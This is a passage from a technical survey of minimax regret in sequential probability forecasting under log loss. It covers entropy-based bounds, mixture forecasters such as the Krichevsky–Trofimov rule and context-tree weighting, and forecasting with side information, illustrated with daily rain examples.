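The remaining step is to bound the regret within a cell, which equals the average regret of the cell's NML distribution, p*, over sequences drawn from p*. For such sequences, the average of ln f(y_t | past) − ln p*(y_t | past) is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence for any expert f, so it is never positive. Subtracting that average can therefore only raise the total, and it leaves a sum of random fluctuations with mean zero. If two experts are close, their fluctuations almost always stay close too. Chaining, a standard technique, approximates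 each expert by members of finer and finer covers and adds up the largest likely errors, which produces the integral.

Dropping the divergence loosens the bound slightly for experts close to p* but greatly for distant ones, so the proof first divides F into cells. The choice of ε balances the number of cells against the regret within each. For a finite set, letting ε go to zero recovers ln N. For the pair of experts with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(2n), the method gives about 10/√n. This has the right dependence on n but is 25 times the true value, so the bound is better suited to finding growth rates than to calculating guarantees.

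### Fading-memory and monotone experts

For families with k parameters, the entropy is typically at most k ln(c√n/ε) for some constant c. The factor √n comes from adding n squared differences in the definition of distance. For large n, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound then becomes

R_n(F) ≤ (k/2) [ln n + ln ln(c√n) − ln k + 2 ln c + 12].

The leading term matches the parametric formula, but the proof requires only the entropy condition. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi do not know whether the second term, which grows as ln ln n, is necessary in general.

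The fading-memory experts, whose one parameter a sets how much extra weight recent days receive, show why the weaker condition is useful. Rissanen's formula would require a central limit theorem for the best-fitting a, which would be extremely difficult to prove because the forecasts change over time and depend on the distant past. The covering argument needs only a few lines. Suppose we clip the forecasts, replacing anything below δ by δ and anything above 1 − δ by 1 − δ. For two values a and b, the forecasts never differ by more than |a − b|, so their logarithms never differ by more than |a − b|/δ, and the distance between the experts is at most √n |a − b|/δ. A grid of about √n/(εδ) values of a therefore covers the set, and

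R_n(F) ≤ ½ ln n + ½ ln ln(√n/δ) + ln(1/δ) + 6.

For a year and δ = 0.01 this comes to 14.6, of which the leading term ½ ln n contributes only 2.95.

Monotone experts form a much larger set. They ignore past weather, and their probability of rain never falls from one day to the next, so each expert is a rising curve with up to n different values. Again let all the forecasts lie between δ and 1 − δ. To cover the set, divide this range into K equal steps and keep only the experts whose forecasts lie on the K + 1 levels. A rising curve on a grid is determined by when it moves up, so there are at most C(n + K, K) such experts, which is at most (2n)^K if K ≤ n. Rounding an expert to the grid changes its forecasts by at most 1/K and its position by at most √n/(δK). To reach a distance of ε we need K = √n/(δε) levels, so the entropy is about

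(√n/(δε)) ln(2n).

In the main bound, this term falls as ε grows, while the integral rises in proportion to √ε. They balance when ε is of order n^(1/6), apart from logarithms and the dependence on δ, and the result is

R_n(F) = O(n^(1/3) δ^(−2/3) (ln n)^(2/3)).

The regret therefore grows as a power of n, faster than it does with any fixed number of parameters. But it grows more slowly than n, so the excess loss per round tends to zero.

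Expert sets can be larger still when outcomes are continuous. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider outcomes between 0 and 1 and experts whose forecasts depend on the last k outcomes. They require that small changes in those outcomes cause only small changes in the log density. If the set of allowed densities has entropy of order ε^(−a), the minimax regret is at most of order n^((a+k)/(2+a+k)). For a = 1, this bound is of order n^(1/2) when k = 1 and about n^0.82 when k = 8.

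### Why the probabilities must stay away from zero

The logarithmic distance is infinite if one expert gives an outcome probability zero and another does not. It can also be very large for experts that are almost the same in practice. For example, one constant expert might give rain a daily probability of one in a million, and another one in a billion. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 6.9, so the distance between the experts over a year is 132. But both experts give almost all their probability to a year without rain, so their minimax regret is below 0.0004.

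The set of all constant experts contains infinitely many pairs like this one and has no finite cover, yet its minimax regret is only about ½ ln(nπ/2). The restriction on the probabilities is therefore unnecessary for this set, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi did not know how to avoid it in general.

Clipping extends the bound to the other experts but adds a term to it. With two outcomes, clipping can reduce the probability that an expert gives to an outcome from 1 to 1 − δ, which adds at most 2δ to the expert's loss in that round. The minimax regret of the original set is therefore at most that of the clipped set plus 2nδ. For fading-memory experts, setting δ = 1/n makes the added term 2 and leaves the regret of order ln n. For monotone experts the bound increases more, because reducing δ lowers 2nδ but raises the factor δ^(−2/3). The best choice, near δ = n^(−2/5), gives a bound of order n^(3/5)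 up to logarithms instead of n^(1/3).

### Square-root entropy

Jia and colleagues avoid clipping the experts in the final bound by comparing square roots of probabilities. The square roots of one in a million and one in a billion differ by less than 0.001, and no two square roots of probabilities differ by more than 1. A list of strategies is a square-root cover at scale α if, for every expert f and every sequence y, some strategy v in the list satisfies

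|√f(j | y_1, ..., y_{t−1}) − √v(j | y_1, ..., y_{t−1})| ≤ α

for every round t and every outcome j. The strategy v may depend on the sequence, whereas the 1999 definition requires one approximation that works for all sequences. This also keeps the list shorter. The square-root entropy H(α) is the logarithm of the size of the smallest cover.

For a fixed number of outcomes, and up to constant and logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is at most

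1 + min over γ > δ > 0 of [nδ + √n ∫_δ^γ √H(α) dα + H(γ)],

where δ is now the finest scale used in the approximation. If H(α) grows as α^(−r) when α shrinks, the bound is of order n^(r/(r+2)) for r ≤ 2 and n^((r−1)/r) for r > 2. The two rates meet at √n when r = 2.

For the monotone experts, each probability q can be written as sin² φ for an angle φ. The square roots of q and 1 − q are then sin φ and cos φ, neither of which changes faster than φ, so about 1/α evenly spaced angles are enough for a grid at scale α. Counting rising curves as before gives an entropy of about (1/α) ln n. This corresponds to r = 1, so the minimax regret is at most of order n^(1/3), up to logarithms, with no lower limit on the experts' probabilities. But for families with a fixed number k of parameters, the logarithmic factors left out of the bound are as large as the regret, so the bound does not recover the constant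 in (k/2) ln n.

### Renewal processes

Both entropies give the wrong minimax regret for one well-known class, the renewal processes. In a renewal process, the numbers of days from one rainy day to the next are independent draws from the same distribution. Csiszár and Shields proved in 1996 that if F contains one expert for every possible distribution of these gaps, the minimax regret is of order √n.

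A counting argument shows why it cannot be larger. An expert's probability for a record depends only on the number of gaps of each length and the number of dry days at the end. All records that share these counts have the same best expert, which gives them a total probability of at most 1. The Shtarkov sum is therefore at most the number of ways to combine an unordered list of gap lengths with a final dry spell. Each such list is a way of writing a whole number as a sum, and Hardy and Ramanujan showed that the number of ways to write n like this grows roughly as e^(2.57√n). For a year, the bound on the regret is about 44, compared with 253 for the set of all strategies.

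Jia and colleagues show that the square-root entropy is still at least of order n. In a year that starts with a long dry spell, an expert with a suitable distribution of gaps can set its chance of another dry day slightly above or below 1/2 on each day of the spell, independently of the other days. This gives 2^n experts with different forecasts along the completely dry record, and at any scale below 1/6 a cover needs a separate strategy for each. The 1999 entropy is also of order n, for a similar reason. Both entropy bounds are therefore no better than the trivial n ln 2.

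The covers have to approximate every expert along every path, even one that hardly affects the regret. The completely dry year is a single sequence, so it adds at most 1 to the Shtarkov sum no matter how many experts disagree about it. Jia and colleagues leave open which definition of entropy would give the correct rate for this class.

### Infinite minimax regret

With m outcomes, minimax regret is at most n ln m. If the outcomes can be any whole number, such as the number of lightning strikes in a day, there is no such limit. For constant experts, Boucheron and colleagues give an exact condition: the minimax regret is finite at every horizon if and only if the Shtarkov sum for a single round,

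S_1 = Σ_x max_f f(x),

is finite. The sum for n rounds cannot be smaller than S_1, because minimax regret never falls with the horizon. It also cannot exceed S_1^n, because the best single expert for n outcomes does no better than a different best expert for each outcome. If F contains every distribution on the whole numbers, for example, each term of S_1 is 1 and the regret is infinite from the first round.

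When S_1 is finite, the regret grows more slowly than n. To prove this, Boucheron and colleagues separate the outcomes up to some number u from the rarer, larger ones, and obtain the bound

n × (the part of S_1 from outcomes above u) + ((u − 1)/2) ln n + 2 ln 2.

If u grows slowly with n, the first two terms are small compared with n. If no expert gives outcome x a probability above C/x², with C large enough, the best choice of u puts the minimax regret between order √n and order √(n ln n).

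When one of the experts generates the data, a forecaster can sometimes do well even if minimax regret is infinite. Minimax redundancy is the smallest bound on expected excess loss over f that a forecaster can guarantee for every expert f in F when f generates the sequence. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so minimax redundancy is never larger than minimax regret. For constant experts with m outcomes, the difference approaches (m − 1)/2 nats as n grows, which is half a nat for rain, where m = 2.

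With infinitely many outcomes, the difference between minimax regret and redundancy can be infinite. In an example from Boucheron and colleagues, expert k gives outcome k a probability of 1/ln k and outcome 0 the rest, for k = 3, 4, 5, .... The single-round sum contains 1/ln 3 + 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 5 + ..., which diverges, so no forecaster can guarantee a finite regret even for one round. But suppose the forecaster gives outcome k a probability proportional to 1/(k (ln k)²) and keeps some probability for outcome 0. If expert k generates the data, outcome k gives the forecaster a loss of about ln k, plus smaller terms, but occurs with probability only 1/ln k. It therefore adds about 1 to the expected loss for every large k, so the redundancy is finite. The redundancy would be infinite if the experts' probabilities fell so slowly that their product with ln k grew without limit.

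Boucheron and colleagues prove that this gap cannot arise if F consists of all constant experts whose probabilities stay below a fixed limit for each outcome. Regret and redundancy are then either both finite or both infinite.

Even a family with one parameter can have infinite minimax regret. *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers* (Merhav, 2026) studies the zeta distributions, which give the whole number x a probability proportional to x^(−β) for some β above 1. They describe data such as word frequencies, where very large values are rare but not negligible. For large x, the best β gives x a probability of about 1/(e x (ln x + 0.577)), and the sum of these terms diverges, so the minimax regret is infinite at every horizon. The redundancy is also infinite.

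The sum diverges extremely slowly. All the outcomes from a million to 10^100 together add only about 1 to it, so the infinite value comes from numbers that no real data set would contain. Keeping β above 1 by any fixed margin makes the regret finite. The integral in the parametric formula also diverges as β approaches 1, but Merhav warns that this does not prove that the redundancy diverges, because Grünwald and Harremoës found a family with an infinite integral and bounded redundancy. When n is large and β is at most 30, lowering the minimum β from 1.1 to 1.000001 raises the minimax redundancy by only about 1.4.

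## Mixture forecasters measured against the minimax value

NML has the lowest possible worst-case regret, but its forecasts can take long sums to compute and usually depend on the horizon. Many forecasters use a mixture instead, and the minimax regret shows how much they lose by doing so. A mixture forecaster gives each expert f in F a nonnegative weight w_f before the first round. The weights sum to 1, and the forecaster's joint distribution is the weighted average of the experts' joint distributions:

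p(y) = Σ_f w_f f(y).

Statisticians call the weights a prior and the strategy a Bayesian mixture. In the individual-sequence setting, the weights need not express a belief that any expert is true.

### How the weights follow the record

The forecast after a past x is p(xj)/p(x), as for any joint distribution. Expert f gives the longer past the probability f(xj) = f(x) f(j | x), so

p(j | x) = Σ_f [w_f f(x)/p(x)] f(j | x).

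The terms in square brackets sum to 1, so the forecast is a weighted average of the experts' forecasts. Each expert's current weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to the past outcomes. After each round, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome and rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

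Suppose two constant experts give rain probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and start with equal weights. The first forecast is 0.5. A rainy day multiplies the weights by 0.2 and 0.8, so they become 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling, and the next forecast is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. After a second rainy day the weights are 1/17 and 16/17, and the forecast is 0.76. A dry day would undo the effect of one rainy day.

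As with the average of the computable predictors, the mixture probability p(y) is at least w_f f(y) on every sequence, so the regret against expert f is at most ln(1/w_f). With N equally weighted experts, the bound is ln N against each of them. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit the analysis of this equal mixture to De Santis and colleagues (1988). If the N experts are certain of N different sequences, the equal mixture gives each of those sequences probability 1/N, as NML does.

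Unequal weights give different guarantees against different experts. With 1,000 forecasting programs and equal weights, the regret bound is 6.91 for each. If the forecaster gives half the weight to one trusted program and divides the rest equally, the bound falls to 0.69 for that program and rises to 7.60 for the others.

### Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule

With infinitely many constant experts, the sum becomes an integral over q, the expert's probability of rain, and the weights become a density w(q). Each expert then has zero weight, so the bound ln(1/w_f) is infinite. But experts with nearly equal q assign nearly equal probabilities to a record, and their combined weight is positive.

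The simplest choice is the uniform density, which gives Laplace's rule. A record with k rainy days out of n then has probability

p(y) = ∫_0^1 q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) dq = 1/[(n + 1) C(n, k)].

This can be shown without calculus by placing n + 1 points at random between 0 and 1. If the first point is q, the number of other points below q is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n, so each count has probability 1/(n + 1). The C(n, k) records with k rainy days share that probability equally.

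The ratio of hindsight likelihood to forecast probability is

M(y)/p(y) = (n + 1) × C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

The part after the multiplication sign is the probability of exactly k rainy days under the expert q = k/n. It cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 when k is 0 or n. The worst-case regret is therefore ln(n + 1), which occurs when every day has the same weather. Koolen points out that this is about twice the minimax value for large n.

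Laplace's rule does badly on these records because the uniform density gives too little weight to extreme experts. In a year of rain, only experts within about 1/365 of certainty do nearly as well as the best one, and they have a total weight of 0.27%. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed the density

w(q) = 1/(π √(q(1 − q))),

which gives the same experts 3.3%. If a of the first t − 1 days were rainy, the resulting forecast of rain is (a + 1/2)/t, as if the forecaster had added half a rainy day and half a dry day to the record, where Laplace's rule adds one of each.

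The worst-case regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule is at most ½ ln n + ln 2. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, prove this by following the quantity A = √n p(y)/M(y) as the record grows. If n days have passed and a of them were rainy, another rainy day multiplies A by

[(a + ½) a^a/(a + 1)^(a+1)] × (1 + 1/n)^(n+½).

The first factor is always above 1/e and the second is always above e, so A increases. By symmetry, A also increases after a dry day. A is 1/2 after one day, so it never falls below that, and the regret, ln(√n/A), is at most ½ ln n + ln 2. Willems and colleagues also note that A never exceeds √(2/π). So the KT rule's regret on every record lies between ½ ln n + 0.226 and ½ ln n + 0.693.

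Here are the regrets over a year of daily forecasts:

| Forecaster | Worst-case regret over n days | Rain every day, n = 365 | 182 rainy days, n = 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NML | about ½ ln(nπ/2) | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| KT rule | at most ½ ln n + ln 2 | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Laplace's rule | ln(n + 1) | 5.90 | 2.73 |

The regret of Laplace's rule is about half a nat below the minimax value on evenly divided records and 2.7 nats above it on records where every outcome is the same. The KT rule's regret stays within a third of a nat of the minimax value on both kinds of record.

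### The three forecasters over two days

All three forecasters start with a 0.5 chance of rain. After a rainy first day, Laplace's rule gives rain a probability of 2/3, the KT rule 3/4 and NML 4/5. The regrets on the sequences 11 (two rainy days) and 10 (a rainy day, then a dry one) are:

| Forecaster | p(11) | Regret on 11 | p(10) | Regret on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/3 | 1.099 | 1/6 | 0.405 |
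| KT rule | 3/8 | 0.981 | 1/8 | 0.693 |
| NML | 2/5 | 0.916 | 1/10 | 0.916 |

The sequences 00 and 01 give the same figures by symmetry. Each step down the table moves probability from 10 to 11, until the two regrets are equal.

NML's second forecast approaches the KT forecast of 3/4 as the horizon grows. In *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki derive a formula for NML's sums over possible futures, which implies that NML's forecast approaches KT's after any fixed past. When the horizon is very distant, NML's early forecasts are therefore almost identical to KT's.

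### Why the KT rule loses a constant at the ends

The KT density is a special case of the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information I(q). Harold Jeffreys proposed this prior because it does not depend on how the experts are labelled.

A standard approximation shows why this choice suits regret. Around the best expert q̂, the likelihood of a long record has the shape of a Gaussian bump with height M(y) and variance 1/(n I(q̂)). The mixture's probability is roughly the area under the bump times the density w(q̂), so

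regret ≈ ½ ln(n/2π) + ln [√I(q̂)/w(q̂)].

If w is proportional to √I, the last term is the same for every q̂, so the regret is nearly equal on all records, as it is for NML. For constant experts, √I(q) = 1/√(q(1 − q)) and w(q) = √I(q)/π, so the regret is about ½ ln(nπ/2), which matches the minimax value.

The approximation fails if nearly every day has the same weather. Substituting q = sin² φ makes the KT density uniform in the angle φ. For a mixed record, the likelihood is a full bump around the best angle. For a completely dry record, the bump is centred on φ = 0, so half of it falls outside the allowed range. The remaining half is wider by a factor of √2, so its area is √2/2, or 71%, of the area for a mixed record. The regret is therefore ½ ln 2, or 0.35, above the minimax value for large n.

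This loss almost disappears when one day in the record differs from the rest. For large n, the KT rule's regret exceeds the minimax value by about 0.04 nats on records with one rainy day and by 0.02 nats on those with two. With m possible outcomes, the loss on a record that contains only one of them is (m − 1)/2 × ln 2, which is 9 nats, or 13 bits, for a 27-symbol alphabet.

Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, looked for strategies that achieve the best constant as well as the right growth rate. In Watanabe and colleagues' description of the two-outcome case, their prior moves a small share ε of the Jeffreys prior's weight to the experts q = 1/n and q = 1 − 1/n, divided between them. The expert 1 − 1/n gives a year of rain a probability of about 1/e, so even a small weight on it greatly raises the mixture's probability for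 that record. On mixed records, the change adds at most −ln(1 − ε) to the regret. Xie and Barron set ε = n^(−1/8), so this increase tends to zero and the worst-case regret approaches the minimax value.

The modified rule's worst-case regret approaches the minimax value very slowly. At n = 365, the original formula gives ε = 0.48, which adds 0.65 to the regret on mixed records, more than the 0.35 that the change was meant to remove. The worst-case regret is 3.83, compared with 3.52 for the unmodified KT rule, and the change improves on that rule only from about 18,500 days. Setting ε to about 0.06 instead gives a worst-case regret over a year of 3.25, close to the minimax value of 3.20. Watanabe and colleagues also found numerically that the modified prior works well when ε is optimised for each n, and much worse with the original formula.

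They propose a simpler correction, which adds slightly less than half a day of each kind of weather to the record:

α = ½ − (ln 2)/(2 ln n).

For a year, α is 0.441 and the worst-case regret is 3.26. This rule is also asymptotically minimax, meaning that the gap between its worst-case regret and the minimax value tends to zero. Barron and colleagues found an exact formula for NML with experts spaced evenly in φ. The formula's extra weight at the two ends is a similar correction to the Jeffreys prior.

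All these corrections depend on n, and Watanabe and colleagues give a reason to think they must. NML planned for a short horizon gives an all-rain record about √2 times as much probability as NML planned for a much longer one, so a single strategy cannot match both. They use this to prove that a strategy that ignores n cannot keep its regret between the minimax value and a level less than ½ ln 2 below it on every sequence, even allowing for errors that vanish as n grows. They conjecture that for many expert sets such a strategy cannot even stay within the upper limit.

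### Where the Jeffreys prior is not enough

Koolen states that the Jeffreys mixture matches the minimax regret, up to a vanishing term, for "suitably regular" families. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that whether this holds depends on the type of family and on the ends of the parameter range. The width of the likelihood bump depends on the curvature in the actual record, whereas the Fisher information averages the curvature over records that the expert would generate. The two agree at the best-fitting expert in exponential families but can differ in other families, which changes the regret by half the logarithm of their ratio.

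Suppose every expert gives a dry day a probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between rain and snow in its own fixed proportion. Dry days do not distinguish these experts, and the Jeffreys prior is suited to records in which a third of the days are dry. On a record with no dry days, split evenly between rain and snow, the curvature of the log likelihood is 1.5 times the Fisher information. This makes the likelihood peak narrower and puts the Jeffreys mixture's regret ½ ln 1.5, or 0.20, above the minimax value. Takeuchi and Barron prove that in general smooth families outside the exponential type, no mixture confined to the family is asymptotically minimax.

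The solution is to give a small weight to experts outside the family F. In the example, these can be experts that forecast other constant probabilities of a dry day. An expert that gives dry days zero probability assigns the troublesome record 1.5^n times as much probability as the corresponding expert in F does, so a tiny weight near that expert is enough. The extra experts are only part of the forecaster's mixture, and regret is still measured against F.

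### Sets on which every mixture does badly

In the examples so far, the mixture's worst-case regret exceeds the minimax regret by a modest constant, and the minimax regret grows with n. For Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's pair of constant experts, which give rain probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(2n), the minimax regret falls towards zero as 1/√n, but the equal mixture's worst-case regret does not.

Consider a record without rain. The first expert gives it a probability of 2^(−n), and the second gives it (1 − 1/n)^n times as much. This factor is always below 1/e, so the average of the two probabilities is less than (1 + 1/e)/2, or 68%, of the better one. The equal mixture's regret on a dry record is therefore always above

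ln [2/(1 + 1/e)] ≈ 0.38.

For n = 2 the experts' probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4, and the whole game fits in a table:

| Sequence | M(y) | NML probability | NML regret | Mixture probability | Mixture regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5625 | 0.429 | 0.272 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.134 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.134 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.156 | 0.470 |

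The Shtarkov sum is 1.3125, so the minimax regret is 0.272. The equal mixture's worst-case regret is 0.470, and the general bound for two experts is ln 2, or 0.693. At n = 100 the minimax regret is 0.039 and the mixture's is 0.381, nearly ten times as large.

The two experts' probabilities differ by the largest factor on completely dry and completely rainy records, and for large n both experts assign these records extremely low probability. NML can therefore give such a record almost as much probability as the better expert does while barely lowering the probabilities of the other records. A mixture must use the same starting weights on every record, and putting more weight on the first expert lowers the regret on a dry record but raises it on a rainy one. At n = 100, every choice of weights has a worst-case regret of at least 0.378.

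A gambler who follows the equal mixture in this example keeps at least 68% of the better expert's money. The mixture's regret is large relative to the minimax regret but small in absolute terms. It can become large when experts combine many such choices. Suppose the forecaster faces 20 blocks of 100 days, and each expert uses one of the two probabilities in each block, which gives about a million experts. The regrets of the blocks add up, so the minimax regret is 0.78, while the equal mixture's worst-case regret is 7.6. The bound ln N is 13.9.

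The same limitation appears even in the one-round game of Barron and colleagues, where writing NML as a mixture requires negative weights. All three outcomes have a hindsight likelihood of 1/2, so the minimax regret is ln 1.5, or 0.405. Every expert gives outcomes 1 and 3 a total probability of at most 4/7, so every mixture does too, and it gives at least one of them a probability of at most 2/7. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least ln(7/4), or 0.560.

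### What the forecaster gets in return

If the starting weights do not depend on n, neither do the forecasts. The KT guarantee holds after every day, so a forecaster can stop at any time or continue indefinitely. NML loses its advantage if the forecaster badly overestimates the horizon, since its early forecasts are then close to the KT rule's. Bartlett and colleagues identified three kinds of family whose optimal forecasts do not depend on the horizon. In these families, the Jeffreys mixture is exactly optimal after a short opening segment.

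Updating a mixture also takes little computation. With N experts, each round takes N multiplications and a rescaling, regardless of how many rounds remain. For constant experts, the forecaster needs only the number of rainy days so far.

If an expert is drawn at random according to the weights and then generates the sequence, the sequence has distribution p, so forecasting with the mixture p minimizes expected log loss. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use this property to evaluate transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They trained one small network on coins whose probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Over 256 predictions for coins of the first kind, the first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding mixtures, the second of which is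 Laplace's rule, differed by 2.290 bits. The comparison concerns expected loss under a known prior, so it does not bound either network's worst-case regret.

### Context-tree weighting

A mixture can cover a set of experts far too large to list. Willems and colleagues designed one for context-tree experts that look back at most D days. Each expert has a tree, whose leaves are the patterns of recent weather it distinguishes, and a probability of rain for each leaf. For example, the tree that looks back a second day only if yesterday was dry has three leaves. There are 677 possible trees for D = 4 and about 2 × 10^45 for D = 8.

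The forecaster mixes twice. For a given tree, it runs a separate KT rule at each leaf, which averages over the leaf's possible probabilities of rain. It then averages over the trees with a recursive formula. Let s be a context, meaning a pattern of recent weather, and let K(s) be the probability that the KT rule gives to the outcomes of all days with that context. Let 0s and 1s be the two contexts that extend s one day further into the past. Then

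V(s) = ½ K(s) + ½ V(0s) V(1s)

if s is shorter than D days, and V(s) = K(s) if it has the full length. The first term treats all days with context s alike, and the second separates them by the weather one day earlier. The value of V for the empty context is the forecaster's probability for the whole record.

Suppose D = 1 and the four days after a rainy day are dry, rain, dry, rain. A single KT rule for all four days assigns this record a probability of 3/128. If days after rain and days after dry weather have separate KT rules, each rule covers two identical outcomes and assigns them a probability of 3/8, so the record's probability is 9/64. The average of 3/128 and 9/64 is about 0.082, and after only four days the tree that uses yesterday's weather has 6/7 of the weight.

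Each new outcome changes K and V only for the contexts that match the most recent days. There are D + 1 of these, so with D = 8 the forecaster averages over 2 × 10^45 trees by updating nine contexts a day. Koolen reports that the method compresses data very well. The basic version needs the D outcomes that precede the first round and a fixed limit on memory, but Willems and colleagues mention a later version that needs neither.

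The formula gives a tree a starting weight of 2^(−c), where c is the number of leaves minus 1, plus the number of leaves at a depth below D. Against the best expert whose tree has L leaves, the regret over n ≥ L rounds is at most

c ln 2 + (L/2) ln(n/L) + L ln 2.

The first term is the extra loss from not knowing the tree, and the other two come from the KT rules at the leaves. For a year with D = 8, the bound against the three-leaf tree is 12.7, of which the first term contributes 3.5. Against the full tree with 256 leaves, the bound is 400, which is useless because the uniform forecaster's total loss is 253. A single worst-case figure for the whole set would not show this difference. The method is useful when a small tree predicts the record well. Over the year, the method's loss is at most 4.3 more than that of the best constant expert.

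## Forecasting with side information revealed before each round

The experts in a context-tree mixture use only past weather, but a real forecaster also reads a barometer. Side information, or the context of a round, is the data a forecaster sees before making that round's forecast. A context can be one pressure reading or thousands of measurements. Context-tree weighting is the special case in which the context is the last few outcomes.

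In round t, the context c_t appears, the forecaster announces its probabilities p_t, and the outcome y_t follows. An expert bases its forecast on past outcomes and on the contexts so far, including the current one. Multiplying the probabilities an expert gave to each observed outcome yields f(y | c), its probability for the outcomes y when the contexts are c = c_1, ..., c_n. The forecaster's probability p(y | c) is computed the same way. The hindsight likelihood M(y | c) is the largest f(y | c) over experts f in F, and the regret is ln [M(y | c)/p(y | c)]. Neither the forecaster nor the experts predict the contexts, so an unusual pressure reading adds no loss by itself.

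A guarantee must hold for every sequence of contexts as well as every sequence of outcomes. The minimax regret is therefore

When the side information c_t is revealed before each forecast p_t, the minimax regret is R_n(F) = max over c_1, min over p_1, max over y_1, ..., max over c_n, min over p_n, max over y_n, of ln [M(y | c)/p(y | c)].

With infinitely many possible contexts, a maximum may be a limit that no single choice reaches.

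Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Binary Alphabets and Large Classes of Experts*, let the permitted contexts depend on what has happened so far. If the only permitted context is the true record of past outcomes, the source has no choice of context, and the game is the same as the one without side information. If the source may instead change up to r outcomes in the record before showing it, the forecaster has to work from a record that may be wrong.

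### Contexts known in advance

The game is easier if the forecaster sees the whole list c_1, ..., c_n before the first forecast. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) calls this fixed design, and uses the name sequential design for the game in which contexts appear one at a time. Once the list is fixed, each expert is just a joint distribution over outcome sequences. Shtarkov's theorem then applies, and the minimax regret for the worst list is

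max over c of ln Σ_y M(y | c).

The forecaster's optimal strategy is NML, computed for the list it has been given.

The bounds for logistic experts given earlier depend on B, the maximum length of an expert's vector of d weights. This dependence is unavoidable in the sequential game, but it can disappear when the forecaster knows the whole list of measurements in advance. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) proves a bound of d ln(en/d) for any such list, with no limit on B, and shows that its order is the best possible in the worst case.

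### Threshold experts over two days

Suppose the context is the air pressure in hectopascals, and F contains one expert for every number a. Expert a assigns probability 1 to rain if the pressure is below a, and probability 0 otherwise.

Suppose the forecaster knows that the pressure will be 1010 on the first day and 1020 on the second. Experts whose threshold a is at most 1010 predict two dry days. Those with a threshold between 1010 and 1020 predict rain and then a dry day, and those with a threshold above 1020 predict two days of rain. No expert predicts a dry day at 1010 followed by rain at 1020. Three outcome sequences therefore have a hindsight likelihood of 1 and the fourth has 0, so the Shtarkov sum is 3 and the minimax regret is ln 3, or 1.099.

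Now suppose the source picks the second pressure after the first outcome. It shows 1020 as before if the first day was rainy, and 1000 if it was dry. In the dry case, the experts that are still correct give different forecasts for the 1000 reading.

| Outcomes | Second pressure, known in advance | M | Second pressure, chosen later | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 1020 | 1 | 1020 | 1 |
| rain, dry | 1020 | 1 | 1020 | 1 |
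| dry, rain | 1020 | 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| dry, dry | 1020 | 1 | 1000 | 1 |
| Sum | | 3 | | 4 |

Every outcome sequence now has a perfect expert, so the minimax regret is ln 4, or 1.386. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret than forecasting 50% on both days.

A forecaster that plans for one sequence of pressures can incur higher regret if a different one is revealed. If the pressures are expected to be 1010 and then 1020, NML gives rain a probability of 2/3 on the first day, because two of the three possible sequences begin with rain. If the first day is dry and the second pressure is instead 1000, the forecaster has already given the dry day a probability of only 1/3, and the lowest regret it can still guarantee is ln 6, or 1.792.

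### From two days to n

When the n pressures are all different and known in advance, an expert's predictions depend only on how many of the pressures lie below its threshold. This number runs from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 possible outcome sequences and the minimax regret is ln(n + 1), or about 5.9 for a year of daily forecasts.

*Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* gives a general bound of this kind for experts that are always certain. The VC dimension d of a set of such experts is the largest number of contexts on which they produce every possible pattern of outcomes. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma from combinatorics, the Shtarkov sum for any fixed list of contexts is at most (n + 1)^d, so the minimax regret is at most d ln(n + 1). Threshold experts have d = 1, since they cannot produce all four patterns on any two pressures, and they attain the bound.

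If the source chooses the pressures during the game, it can repeat the two-day trick indefinitely. Each outcome narrows the range of thresholds that are still correct, and the source sets the next pressure at the midpoint of that range. Some of the remaining experts predict rain at the midpoint and others predict a dry day, so either outcome leaves at least one expert correct. After n days, each of the 2^n possible outcome sequences has a perfect expert, so the minimax regret is n ln 2, or 253 for a year.

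That is also the regret against the set of all strategies. The optimal forecaster announces 50% every day and never looks at the barometer, even though a single threshold on its reading might predict the weather perfectly. Minimax regret is useless as a benchmark here, because the strategy that achieves it ignores the information that the experts use.

The example does not require the experts to be certain. *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty, 2023) describes thresholds that give rain one probability on one side and a different one on the other. Against these experts, regret of order ln n is possible if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, but regret grows in proportion to n if an adversary picks them. Logistic experts with unlimited weights have the same problem, because a very steep logistic curve is almost a threshold.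 Their sequential bounds must therefore depend on B. After n halvings the readings differ by about 2^(−n), so an expert needs weights of about 2^n to separate them, and ln B grows in proportion to n.

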